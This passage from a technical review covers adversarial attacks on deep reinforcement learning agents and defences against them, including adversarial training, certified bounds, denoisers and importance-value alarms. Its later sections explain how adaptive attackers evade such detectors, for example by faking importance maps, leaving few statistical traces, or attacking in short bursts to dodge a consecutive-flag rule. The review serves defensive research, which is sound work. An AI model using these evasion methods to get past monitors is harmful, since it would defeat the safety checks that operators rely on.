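penalty = Σ over s of the maximum over ŝ in B(s) of [ μ(ŝ) − μ(s) ]² / (2σ²),

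where s runs over observations from training and B(s) contains every observation within ε of s. For a DQN agent, the penalty stops falling once the preferred action leads all others by a fixed margin throughout B(s).

Suppose the toy drone's score sets its average rate of turn, with σ = 0.1. An attacker with an ε of 0.04 can shift the score by 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2²/(2 × 0.1²) = 2. Halving all the weights reduces the penalty to 0.5, but the drone also turns half as hard for a real obstacle. The policy cannot distinguish a false change of 0.04 from a true one, so it reacts less to both.

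Zhang and colleagues either searched for the largest change in the action, using gradients with added random noise, or calculated an upper limit on that change and penalised the limit instead.

The penalty worked well in several tasks. In Pong, a PGD attack with an ε of 1/255 reduced an ordinary DQN agent's score from 21 to −21, the worst possible, but left the hardened agent's at 21. Under the strongest attack, an ordinary simulated humanoid's score fell from 5,271 to 884, while a hardened one's fell only from 6,624 to 6,074.

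### Training against a learned attacker

The penalty treats all moments alike, although a small error can topple a robot at one moment and do nothing at another. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained agents against the learned attacker they had developed, which plans for the whole episode. The agent and the attacker take turns training while the other stays fixed. The researchers call this alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA.

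They also gave the agent a memory, because a single observation may be false. In the grid world where the attacker had led the agent into traps, a policy with just eight internal memory states earned almost the full reward under the same attack.

The table shows average scores without an attack and under the most damaging of six kinds of attack. For each entry, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The agents in the last two columns have memory.

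| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Penalty only | ATLA only | ATLA and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The combination was the most robust on all four robots. ATLA alone did poorly on Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers, compared with 17 or fewer for the others. An attacker has to learn a change for each number, so the one used in training may have been too weak. Memory without ATLA gave no protection on HalfCheetah, where the agent scored −886 under attack.

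### Harder tests in 2026

An agent can look robust because nobody has found the right attack. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the attacker settings that do the most damage to one agent often don't work against another. Testing an agent with only a few settings therefore overstates its robustness.

In a companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers against each agent. They compared the 2020 penalty with two other additions to the loss, Radial and WocaR-RL. Radial trains the policy on the worst action probabilities an attacker could cause. WocaR-RL estimates the worst-case return of each action and favours actions with high estimates.

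They also introduced a family of methods called RaC, which adjusts λ during training. The developer sets the maximum share of the score that an attack may take away, for example 20 percent. λ rises when the estimated loss is above that limit and falls when it is below. The table shows scores without an attack and under the worst of three kinds of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
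|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2020 | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL and penalty | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| Radial and penalty | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

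RaC-SA did best on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on the other two robots. On Walker2d, the agent with only the penalty scored 401, far below the 2,908 reported in the 2021 study at the same ε. The two studies used different agents, so the larger set of attackers may not explain the whole gap. The collapse of WocaR-RL is weaker evidence against that method than it seems, because this test removed a version of the penalty that the original method includes.

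The 2026 score for each method comes from the agent that did best under attack, so it shows what the method can achieve rather than what a developer should expect. The 2021 study reported a median instead.

The permitted loss is also not a reliable limit. RaC-Radial lost 43 percent of its score on Hopper with a limit of 20 percent, while RaC-SA lost less than 4 percent on HalfCheetah with a limit of 50 percent. The method estimates the loss from a bound like the one Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020, but leaves out some terms in practice. Andam and colleagues also corrected the 2020 bound. The factor in front of the largest reward should be 2/(1 − γ)², which is 200 instead of 182 for γ = 0.9.

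Their other paper introduces Advis, which estimates the return under attack from ordinary training episodes. It gives each episode a weight, the product over all steps of

probability of the action under the worst attack ÷ probability of the action without it.

This technique is called importance sampling and is unrelated to input importance. The weights can shrink quickly. If the ratio is 0.8 at each of 20 steps, the product is about 0.01, so the researchers use short stretches of each episode. Andam and colleagues report better worst-case performance than existing methods. Advis also needs neither ATLA's extra episodes nor WocaR-RL's extra network.

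### What a certified bound guarantees

Within its assumptions, a certified bound proves that the next attack will fail, which even 2,328 failed attacks cannot prove. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes such bounds as a way out of the repeated contest between attackers and defenders.

The simplest certificate covers one action. An attack of size ε can move the toy drone's score of 0.15 by at most 5ε. When ε is 0.02, the score stays between 0.05 and 0.25, so no attack of that size can make the drone turn left. When ε is 0.04, the range includes negative scores, so the certificate fails.

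A program calculates such ranges for a deep network layer by layer, and they are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but a program that treats the neurons separately calculates a range from −1 to 1. An action without a certificate may therefore still be safe. One of the hardened Pong agents of 2020 kept its perfect score under attack although none of its actions had a certificate.

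A certificate for single actions does not say how much reward the agent will earn. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) certifies the expected return by policy smoothing, in which the agent adds random noise to its own observations. The noise blurs the difference between attacked and normal observations. In the standard version with Gaussian noise, if the return exceeds some level with probability p, then under attack it still does so with a probability of at least

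Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ the standard deviation of the noise and B the overall size of the attacker's changes in the whole episode. If p is 0.9 and B equals σ, the guarantee is 0.61. Applying this to every level of return gives a lower bound on the average. Because p has to be estimated from a limited number of runs, the bound itself holds only with a stated probability.

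The bound is hard to use against an attacker who alters every frame. Changing each of the 7,056 pixels in an Atari frame by 0.001 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.084. Over 1,000 frames, the norm grows to about 2.7. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.7 would obscure an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* found that training agents to give extra weight to bad outcomes generally raised their certified bounds, but that too much caution lowered them again.

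None of these certificates covers an attack outside the set B(s) or the budget B. For example, a projected pattern that makes a car look metres closer changes the depth image by far more than a small ε. A certified action may also be bad, because the certificate guarantees only that the attacker cannot change it.

### What hardening costs

Critics object that a hardened agent performs worse when nobody attacks it. On HalfCheetah, the penalty alone reduced the normal score by about half, and combining it with ATLA reduced the score by 13 percent. With the largest λ that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2021, Hopper's normal score fell to 1,436.

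Defenders can point to the humanoid, whose normal score rose by 26 percent with the penalty, perhaps because smoother behaviour is easier to learn in a task with so many inputs. They can also argue that a fixed λ causes much of the loss, which RaC is meant to avoid. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the 2026 comparison includes no ordinarily trained agent. The developer still has to choose the permitted loss, and a strict limit can leave the agent vulnerable. With a limit of 10 percent, RaC-Radial scored only 888 under attack on HalfCheetah.

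A second objection is that the training is designed to protect only against perturbations up to the assumed ε. Protection can extend further, as when Shi and colleagues' retrained walking robot withstood larger orientation errors than those in the original attack. But a developer can't simply train with a very large ε, because the agent would then have to ignore differences that matter.

Hardening may also create new weaknesses. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared ordinary Atari agents with agents hardened by the penalty. Korkmaz searched for the smallest image change that altered each agent's preferred action, then split that change into spatial frequencies. High frequencies are fine detail, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, like those from a shadow. The changes that misled hardened agents lay more in the low frequencies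 than those that misled ordinary agents.

This shift doesn't by itself prove that the agents became more sensitive to low frequencies. If training removes the fine-grained weaknesses, the broader ones will be the easiest to exploit even if they haven't grown. Korkmaz's second experiment is stronger evidence for new weaknesses. Korkmaz set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how much value the agent would lose by taking the action it then preferred. This form of masking produces a map of input importance.

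In Freeway, the ordinary agent's map highlighted the area where the agent plays, while the hardened agent's map showed a grid unrelated to that area. In Pong, the ordinary agent's sensitivity was about as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 2,480 pixels, compared with four pixels for the hardened agent. A second map, based on action probabilities, showed almost no difference in concentration between the two agents. Even so, anyone who hardens a policy should retrain an importance-based detector afterwards, because the policy's normal importance values may have changed.

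Korkmaz also found attacks that worked within ε = 1/255, the bound the agents had been hardened against, and describes this as overcoming a certified defence. A valid certificate rules out such attacks, so they must have succeeded at steps whose actions had no certificate.

Defenders can reply that B(s) does not have to be a per-pixel limit. A developer worried about shadows can include gradual changes in brightness and train against those too. This is a fair answer to any particular weakness, but the developer has to anticipate that weakness.

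### Cleaning the observation

Detection and robustness can also work together. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) left the policy unchanged and placed two recurrent networks in front of it. The first, a detector, learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations. If any value in its copy differs from the corresponding value in the received observation by more than a threshold, the second, a denoiser, replaces the observation with an estimate of the true one.

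The denoiser needs pairs of true and attacked observations for training. The researchers made these by altering recordings of normal episodes, so no robot had to fall during training. They used two kinds of attack to create the pairs and tested the defence on four, including a learned attacker.

The defence protected five simulated robots, each with a PPO policy and a policy trained with TD3, a successor of DDPG. It kept between 91 and 100 percent of the normal score. Under the learned attack, the TD3 humanoid scored 585 without the defence and 5,130 with it. The detector was at least 95 percent accurate in normal operation, and its false alarms did little harm because the agent acted on a cleaned observation instead of stopping.

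Xiong and colleagues call their results comparable with ATLA's because their agents had the higher worst score under attack in five of ten comparisons. But four of those five wins came from TD3 policies, while ATLA trains its agents with PPO. Among the PPO policies, ATLA had the higher worst score on four of the five robots.

They also tested attackers who knew about the defence and tried to mislead the detector, the denoiser and the policy together. The largest drop in reward was an encouraging 28 percent. But in many cases the agent scored higher against the informed attacker than against the uninformed one, by as much as 63 percent. An informed attacker could always use the uninformed attack instead, so the informed attacks tested were clearly not the strongest possible.

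Input importance can guide how an agent cleans up attacked input. *BARReL* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) gives Atari agents an attention module, a small part of the network that learns which regions of the image matter. During an attack, the agent multiplies the output of an early layer by the module's attention map, which suppresses disturbances in unimportant regions.

With an ε of 0.05, the method raised the attacked score in Breakout from 1.5 to 6.3, though the same agent scored about 97 without an attack. In Ms. Pac-Man the attacked score was 687, compared with 504 for the best alternative, and in Space Invaders it rose only from 166.5 to 170. The limited gain is understandable because the attacker also alters the important regions, and the agent must calculate the attention map from the attacked image. Bykovets and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the cleaning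 step.

### Switching between policies in flight

A drone could also carry several policies and switch between them. Panda and Guo trained four robust DDPG policies for their simulated drone against an adversary that contributed 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of each action. No single policy was best at every attack strength, so they added a program that chooses among these four and an ordinary policy.

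The program uses discounted Thompson sampling. It counts each policy's successes and failures and uses them to estimate a range of plausible success rates. It then draws one rate at random from each range and uses the policy with the highest draw, so a policy with few trials is still sometimes chosen. The program multiplies the weight of old results by 0.8 at each step, leaving about a tenth of the original weight after ten steps, so it can adapt when the attack changes.

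In 100 test flights among four moving obstacles, under a 50-step PGD attack, switching increased the average reward by about 50 percent. Safety improved less, with around 5 percent more conflict-free flights than one established robust method and 10 percent more than another.

The researchers also gave the drone a false position, as a hijacker might, and switching again earned the highest reward. However, the test was mild, because the error was only 0.04 to 0.06 units on a course almost 13 units long, and the safety radius around the drone was 1.5 units.

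Panda and Guo call their system antifragile, meaning that it improves under attack. To prove this, they start with an inequality between two quantities and conclude that the quantities' rates of change obey it too, which does not follow. The case for switching therefore depends on the simulations.

In those simulations, a policy counts as successful if the attack hardly shifts the critic's value estimates. Measuring that shift requires the unaltered observations, which a drone under attack does not have. It would instead have to compare its current estimates with those recorded on normal flights and decide whether the difference came from an attacker or from an unfamiliar place, as a detector must.

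## Whether importance values can be trusted against an informed attacker

An attacker who knows how a detector works can plan the attack around it. FlyTrap tested this kind of attack on PercepGuard, which missed almost every attempt. For an alarm that reads importance values, it matters whether the values describe what drives the agent's action and, separately, whether an attacker can change the action while keeping the values normal. The values could explain the action poorly and still make a good alarm, or explain it well and still be easy to fake.

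### Random networks as a check

A saliency map can look convincing just because it outlines the objects in an image, which an edge filter would also do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time. A map that describes what the network has learned should then change. A second test compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels.

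According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, Adebayo and colleagues observed that the maps from two gradient-related methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, depended on neither the network's weights nor its training data. A developer can't use such maps to explain why a particular network made a decision.

The toy drone gives an idea of how SHAP values would perform. Suppose we shift each weight to the next input, so that (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5) becomes (−1.5, 2, −1, 0.5). Ignoring signs, the rank correlation between the old and new gradients is 0, as it should be for unrelated maps, but the correlation between the old and new SHAP values, with a baseline of zero, is 0.6. Each SHAP value is a weight multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline, so inputs with large readings tend to get large values whatever the weights are.

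One shuffle of four weights is weak evidence, but DeepSHAP also multiplies by the difference between the input and a baseline when applied to a deep network. Its importance map for a depth image is therefore partly a copy of that image. The drone's image-based detector may have learned from this copy as well as from how the policy uses the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the random-weight test proves, because the result depends on the task. Its experiments used images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape, so a good map had to highlight a different object for each. On tasks like this, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore pass on another, so a developer would have to run the test on the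 agent in question.

Neither Hickling and colleagues nor Wang and Aouf report such a test for their policies. The drone study compared the sum of the SHAP values with the turning command, but this is a weak check because the sum rule makes the two match however the method divides credit among the inputs.

### Explanations of game-playing agents

Researchers often use saliency maps to explain an agent's strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed such explanations and found them often subjective and impossible to disprove. They proposed testing them by changing the game. For example, if a saliency map of Breakout highlights a gap in the wall, someone might conclude that the agent aims for gaps. If so, moving the gap should move both the highlight and the agent's aim. After evaluating three types of saliency map on Atari games, they concluded that the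 maps are better suited to exploring an agent's behaviour than to explaining it.

A more mechanical test is to remove the inputs that an explanation rates as important and measure how far the agent's performance falls. Removing the inputs rated as unimportant should make little difference. Cheng and colleagues describe this test as the common way to measure whether an explanation is faithful to a reinforcement learning agent.

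In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) combined a test of this kind with the random-weight test to compare five masking methods on agents trained for four Atari games. The importance values from a popular method that adds noise to parts of the frame hardly changed when they randomized the output layer, which sets the action values. They fixed this by measuring the effect on a specific action instead of on all the outputs together. The best methods for explaining the agent's choice of action differed from the best ones for explaining its estimate of the situation.

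Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, object to masking itself because it disturbs one small region at a time and so misses the joint effect of several regions. An agent that receives only the parts of the frame highlighted by the map may not choose the same action. They instead train a separate network to produce the maps, and this method was more faithful than five others across six environments.

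The objection applies less to SHAP values, which account for combinations of inputs, as in the example of fever and cough. But DeepSHAP only approximates these values, and the comparison of five methods did not include SHAP.

There may also be no single correct set of importance values for a decision. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that applied six importance methods to four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no importance method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. A drone's SHAP values are one defensible account of its decision, and a different method could give a very different one.

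### Why a poor explanation might still work as an alarm

A detector can use inaccurate importance values as long as they differ consistently between normal and attacked observations. Even an importance map that ignored the network's weights might show the noise that an attacker had added to the image.

How well the importance values explain the agent's action still matters for attacks that were absent from the detector's training data. The argument for importance-based detection is that any attack must change what drives the action, and that the importance values will reflect the change. If the values don't track what drives the action, the detector has only learned the traces left by the attacks it was trained on, and a new attack may leave different ones.

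*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that the traces do vary. Its detector for image classifiers adds random noise to each image and measures how much the noise changes the importance values and the classifier's scores for the classes. It learns its thresholds from normal images alone. On handwritten digits (MNIST), the noise had a larger effect on attacked images than on normal ones. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 it had a smaller effect on attacked images, so a rule learned from the digits would have classified attacked photographs as normal and normal ones as attacked.

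The type of attack mattered too. The table gives the detector's AUC for attacks with an ε of 8/255. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are larger collections of photographs, and the classifiers' names are in brackets.

| Images | FGSM | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
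| ImageNet (MobileNet) | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet (ResNet) | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.37 |

BIM and PGD are similar attacks. Here they differed in the random starting point and the number of steps, 10 for BIM and 40 for PGD. Yet in the last row, the detector separated PGD images almost perfectly and did worse than guessing on BIM images. An excellent result against one gradient attack can therefore be very weak evidence of how a detector will perform against another. The drone's detector has been tested only against BIM, and the lander's only against FGSM.

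### Keeping the values normal

Importance values can also be attacked. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that tiny changes to an image can greatly alter its saliency map without changing the classifier's answer. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) showed that they could produce almost any map they chose while leaving the output nearly unchanged. They attributed this weakness to curvature, because where a network's output curves sharply, a small change to the input can greatly change the gradient while barely affecting the output. They proved a limit on this effect that depends on the curvature, and found that smoothing the network made its maps harder to manipulate.

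These attacks change the explanation without changing the decision, so an attacker could use them to set off the alarm on a drone that is flying correctly. The false alarm could itself do harm, because in Hickling and colleagues' published procedure the drone stops when the detector reports an attack.

To evade the alarm, the attacker needs the reverse: a different action with normal importance values. For methods that obey the sum rule, the values can't all stay as they were. If x is the true observation and x′ the attacked one, then

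|φ₁(x′) − φ₁(x)| + … + |φₙ(x′) − φₙ(x)| ≥ |f(x′) − f(x)|.

In the attack on the toy drone, both sides equal 0.20. The attacker cannot avoid this minimum but can try to spread it over many values. In the drone study, an attack must move the network's output by at least 1 to count as successful. Spread evenly, a change of 1 is about 0.000006 for each of the 163,840 values in the depth images, but about 0.02 for each of the 48 intermediate values. An attack may therefore be harder to hide from a detector that monitors a narrow layer.

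The inequality gives less protection than it seems to, because the attacker only has to imitate the importance values of some ordinary turn. The sum also includes values for the bearing and the distance to the goal, which the drone's detectors leave out because the attack alters only the depth image. In a non-linear network, a false depth image can change how much an accurate bearing contributes, and the detectors would miss that part of the change.

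Huai, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations*, carried out the first study of attacks on explanations of reinforcement learning agents. They treated the choice of attack as an optimization problem and supported the resulting attacks with theory and experiments. They also showed how an attacker could poison the model itself. They targeted explanations, not detectors built on them, but poisoning would be a particular problem for a detector, because one that learned its normal values from a poisoned policy would accept the poisoned values as normal.

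### The record of detectors against adaptive attackers

Detectors of attacks on image classifiers have a discouraging record against informed attackers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten published detectors they examined, using attacks that took the detector into account. Bhusal and colleagues mention a later case, involving a detector by Roth and colleagues that measured how a classifier's scores reacted to noise. Hosseini and colleagues evaded it by making the scores of attacked images react like those of normal images.

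*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a theoretical reason for these failures. If a detector accepts normal images and catches every successful attack up to size ε, we can use it to build a classifier that withstands every attack up to size ε/2. The classifier searches all images within ε/2 of its input for one that the detector accepts, then classifies that image.

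The search can't fail, because the unaltered image is within ε/2. Any other image it finds is within ε of the unaltered one, so the detector would have rejected it if it led to a wrong answer. The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof means that a claim of near-perfect detection is also a claim about robustness. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors examined would imply classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built.

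The same reasoning applies to an agent if "wrong answer" means an action that differs too much from the normal one. Wang and Aouf's detector was about 99 percent accurate for attacks from 5/255 to 20/255. If it did that well against every possible attack, one could use the existing policy and detector to build a slow but robust lander that would withstand nearly all attacks up to 10/255. At that strength, the real lander landed successfully only one time in five under plain FGSM. More likely, the 99 percent accuracy holds for FGSM but not for attacks in general.

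At least one detector for agents still mostly works under such tests. The curvature detector of Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen lost only about a quarter of its detection rate when the attacker took it into account.

### How far PASA holds up

Bhusal and colleagues are among the few who have tested an importance-based detector against adaptive attackers. They calculate importance with integrated gradients, a method that obeys the sum rule:

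importance of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for input i on the straight line from b to x,

where b is the baseline. For the single neuron used earlier to explain DeepSHAP, which outputs 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 when that is positive, the gradient is zero for the first two thirds of the line and (2, 1) for the rest. The averages are 2/3 and 1/3, the same values that DeepSHAP gives.

The researchers attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with PGD. They then repeated the attack in three versions, with the added goal of keeping the importance values, the classifier's scores, or both close to those of the unaltered image. All of them fooled the classifier every time.

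| Attack | AUC of the detector | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 0.98 | 0.065 s |
| Also imitates importance values | 0.75 | 26.21 s |
| Also imitates scores | 0.76 | 0.32 s |
| Imitates both | 0.69 | 28.33 s |

The attacker only partly succeeded in faking the importance values, with the attacked maps overlapping the originals by 43 percent on average. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two goals, keeping the wrong answer and reproducing the explanation of the right one. They add that the importance method matters. The plain gradient is easier to fake, and other researchers have produced convincing false maps for guided backpropagation and for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer.

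They didn't test DeepSHAP. It might share some of integrated gradients' resistance because it also obeys the sum rule. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT, the method behind DeepSHAP, approaches integrated gradients when the inputs differ only slightly from the baseline.

Bhusal and colleagues call the detector's performance under the combined attack competitive. Its AUC of 0.69 beat those of four other detectors on the same images, the best of which reached 0.59. But 0.69 is still poor for detecting attacks. If the detector's scores for normal and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.69 would mean catching about 5 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, compared with about 72 percent for an AUC of 0.98.

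A stronger attack might lower the score further. The detector measures how importance values change when it adds noise, but the attacker imitated only the values without noise. The attacker also tried to copy the importance map of one particular image, although any map that the detector accepts would have been enough.

The combined attack's slowness is an obstacle today. A drone that makes a decision every 0.076 seconds would make more than 300 decisions in the 26 seconds it takes to fake one importance map. However, imitating only the scores took 0.32 seconds and lowered the AUC almost as much. An attacker can also prepare in advance, as Tekgul and colleagues did with fixed patterns that take almost no time to apply. Nobody seems to have tried to design a fixed pattern that also keeps the importance values normal.

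The detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.59 when the researchers limited the overall size of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. They also say that the method doesn't work directly on patches, which many physical attacks use.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments separated the contribution of importance values from that of the classifier's scores, which the drone and lander studies did not do. The scores alone were better for one CIFAR-10 classifier. For the other, importance values alone were nearly as good as the full detector. On ImageNet, the combination was clearly better than either alone. This is some of the best evidence that importance values can add information to a detector, though it comes from classifiers rather than reinforcement learning agents.

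### Attacks that leave few statistical traces

An attacker can also aim to defeat all detectors at once. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer et al., 2024) limits how far an attack can change the statistics of the whole observation sequence. It measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Tekgul and colleagues used for action sequences. These attacks were harder to detect than earlier ones, both for automated detectors and for a small group of human participants.

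If the divergence is zero, attacked episodes are statistically identical to normal ones, and no detector that relies on the observations can do better than guessing. Suppose a delivery drone receives the name of one of two equally likely depots at take-off. If an attacker always swaps the names, every parcel goes to the wrong depot, but every flight looks like an ordinary flight to the depot the drone was given.

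Importance values would not help, because any information they contain about an attack is already in the observations. An alarm could detect the swap only with outside information, such as a second copy of the order.

An attacker cannot always hide an attack this well. When a drone turns left, its view should shift to match, so an attacker who wants to hide a wall has to keep the false scene consistent with every movement. That requires control of the observations throughout the flight and a good model of the environment. Avoiding traces also rules out many of the most damaging changes, so even an imperfect detector can reduce the harm.

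### Importance values as a guide for the attacker

An attacker can use importance values to choose which inputs are worth changing. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) describes an attack that uses them in place of the gradient. Unlike FGSM, this attack concentrates on the influential pixels and makes larger changes to those with larger SHAP values. It weakens the evidence for the correct class and strengthens the evidence against it.

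The attack fooled the classifier more often than FGSM on three of four image datasets. On human faces, for example, it succeeded 98 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for FGSM. FGSM did better on photographs of cats and dogs, succeeding 98 percent of the time compared with 89 percent.

The comparison doesn't show that SHAP values make attacks stronger in general, because Mollard and colleagues didn't give both attacks the same ε. They chose each attack's strength by eye so that the changes were barely visible.

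An alarm that calculates SHAP values on board reveals little to an attacker who already has the policy's weights, because that attacker can calculate them too. But if a drone transmitted its importance values to an operator, an eavesdropper without the weights could learn from them which parts of the scene the policy relies on.

### The missing experiment

Neither the drone's detector nor the lander's has been tested against an unfamiliar type of attack or an adaptive attacker, although Hickling and colleagues mention a black-box attack on the detector as future work. The results so far show that importance values can reveal a known type of attack by someone unaware of the detector.

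A decisive experiment would train three detectors on the same flights by one agent, such as the depth-image drone. One detector would use the SHAP values, one the intermediate values behind them and one the depth images, and all three would need the same false-alarm rate. Hickling and colleagues assume that the changes in the depth image are too small for a network to recognize without SHAP values, but they don't report testing this.

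The researchers would first try attacks that were not used in training, including PGD, a fixed pattern, a learned attacker and the smoothed perturbations of 2026. They would then design a separate adaptive attack for each detector, with full knowledge of the policy, the importance calculation and the detector. They would measure success by the share of flights that the attacker ruins before the alarm goes off. Because a weak attack can make any defence look good, as in the tests of Xiong and colleagues, they should try many attacks, always including the ordinary one, and count the most damaging.

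It would be worth running the adaptive attacks twice, once with unlimited computing time and once within the drone's 0.076 seconds per decision. A detector that failed only when the attacker had unlimited time would still be useful for now. If the adaptive attacker ruined as many flights with the SHAP-based alarm as without any alarm, importance values would add no security. If the SHAP-based alarm still worked and the alarm based on intermediate values did not, the extra computation for SHAP would be justified. If both worked equally well, the intermediate values would be preferable because the policy computes them anyway.

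## False alarms and speed in flight

An alarm can fail even if no attacker knows about it. If it often goes off during normal flights, the operator will learn to ignore it, and if it goes off too late, the drone may already have hit a wall. The published accuracy figures are little help in judging either problem. Hickling and colleagues' drone detector scored 91 percent on a test in which attacks made up half of the observations, but a drone in service might fly for months without being attacked.

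### When attacks are rare

Operators need to know the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real. If p is the share of steps under attack, then

precision = p × detection rate / [ p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate ].

When p is tiny, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having it.

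The same calculation for the drone requires assumptions, so its results are illustrative. Suppose the detector has a detection rate of 91 percent and a false-alarm rate of 9 percent, which fits its published accuracy, and that a ten-minute flight includes one attack lasting five steps. Each step takes 0.076 seconds with the detector running, which allows about 13 checks a second.

- The detector makes about 7,900 checks during the flight.
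- It flags about 4.6 of the five attacked steps.
- It also flags about 710 normal steps, more than one every second.
- Only 0.6 percent of its alarms are real.

Hickling and colleagues sorted the errors into false alarms and missed attacks but published only the combined accuracy, so the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 18 percent. At 18 percent, the flight would have about 1,400 false alarms.

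For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.06 percent, or one normal step in 1,700. Network intrusion detectors rarely do that well. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts most machine-learning detectors at around one in 100, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000. Assuming one attack per flight is also generous to the detector. If only one flight in 1,000 were attacked, there would be about 156,000 false alarms for every real one.

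Tests often hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. In the satellite study by Wang and colleagues, an attack began with probability 0.2 and lasted several frames. If every normal frame had that chance of starting an attack, more than half of all frames were under attack.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend reporting precision alongside the detection rate. Of the 49 security-paper authors they surveyed, 77 percent agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in the field. The base rate still matters for newer systems. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with a respectable AUC of 0.879, which raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 percent of runs were attacks.

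### Several alarms in a row

One remedy is to sound the alarm only after the detector flags several steps in a row. If each error were independent of the others, the chance of five false flags in a row would be 0.09⁵, or about six in a million. The table applies this rule to the same imaginary flight.

| Flags needed in a row | False alarms per flight | Five-step attacks caught | Earliest alarm |
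|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 710 | over 99.9% | 0.08 s |
| 2 | 64 | 99% | 0.15 s |
| 3 | 5.8 | 89% | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.30 s |
| 5 | 0.05 | 62% | 0.38 s |

With five flags, the detector would raise a false alarm in about one flight in 20, but it would miss more than a third of five-step attacks because it would have to recognize every attacked step. Longer attacks would be much easier to catch, and one of 30 steps would trigger the rule more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker who knew the rule could attack for four steps, pause and attack again, and would set off the alarm only if a false flag fell next to one of these bursts.

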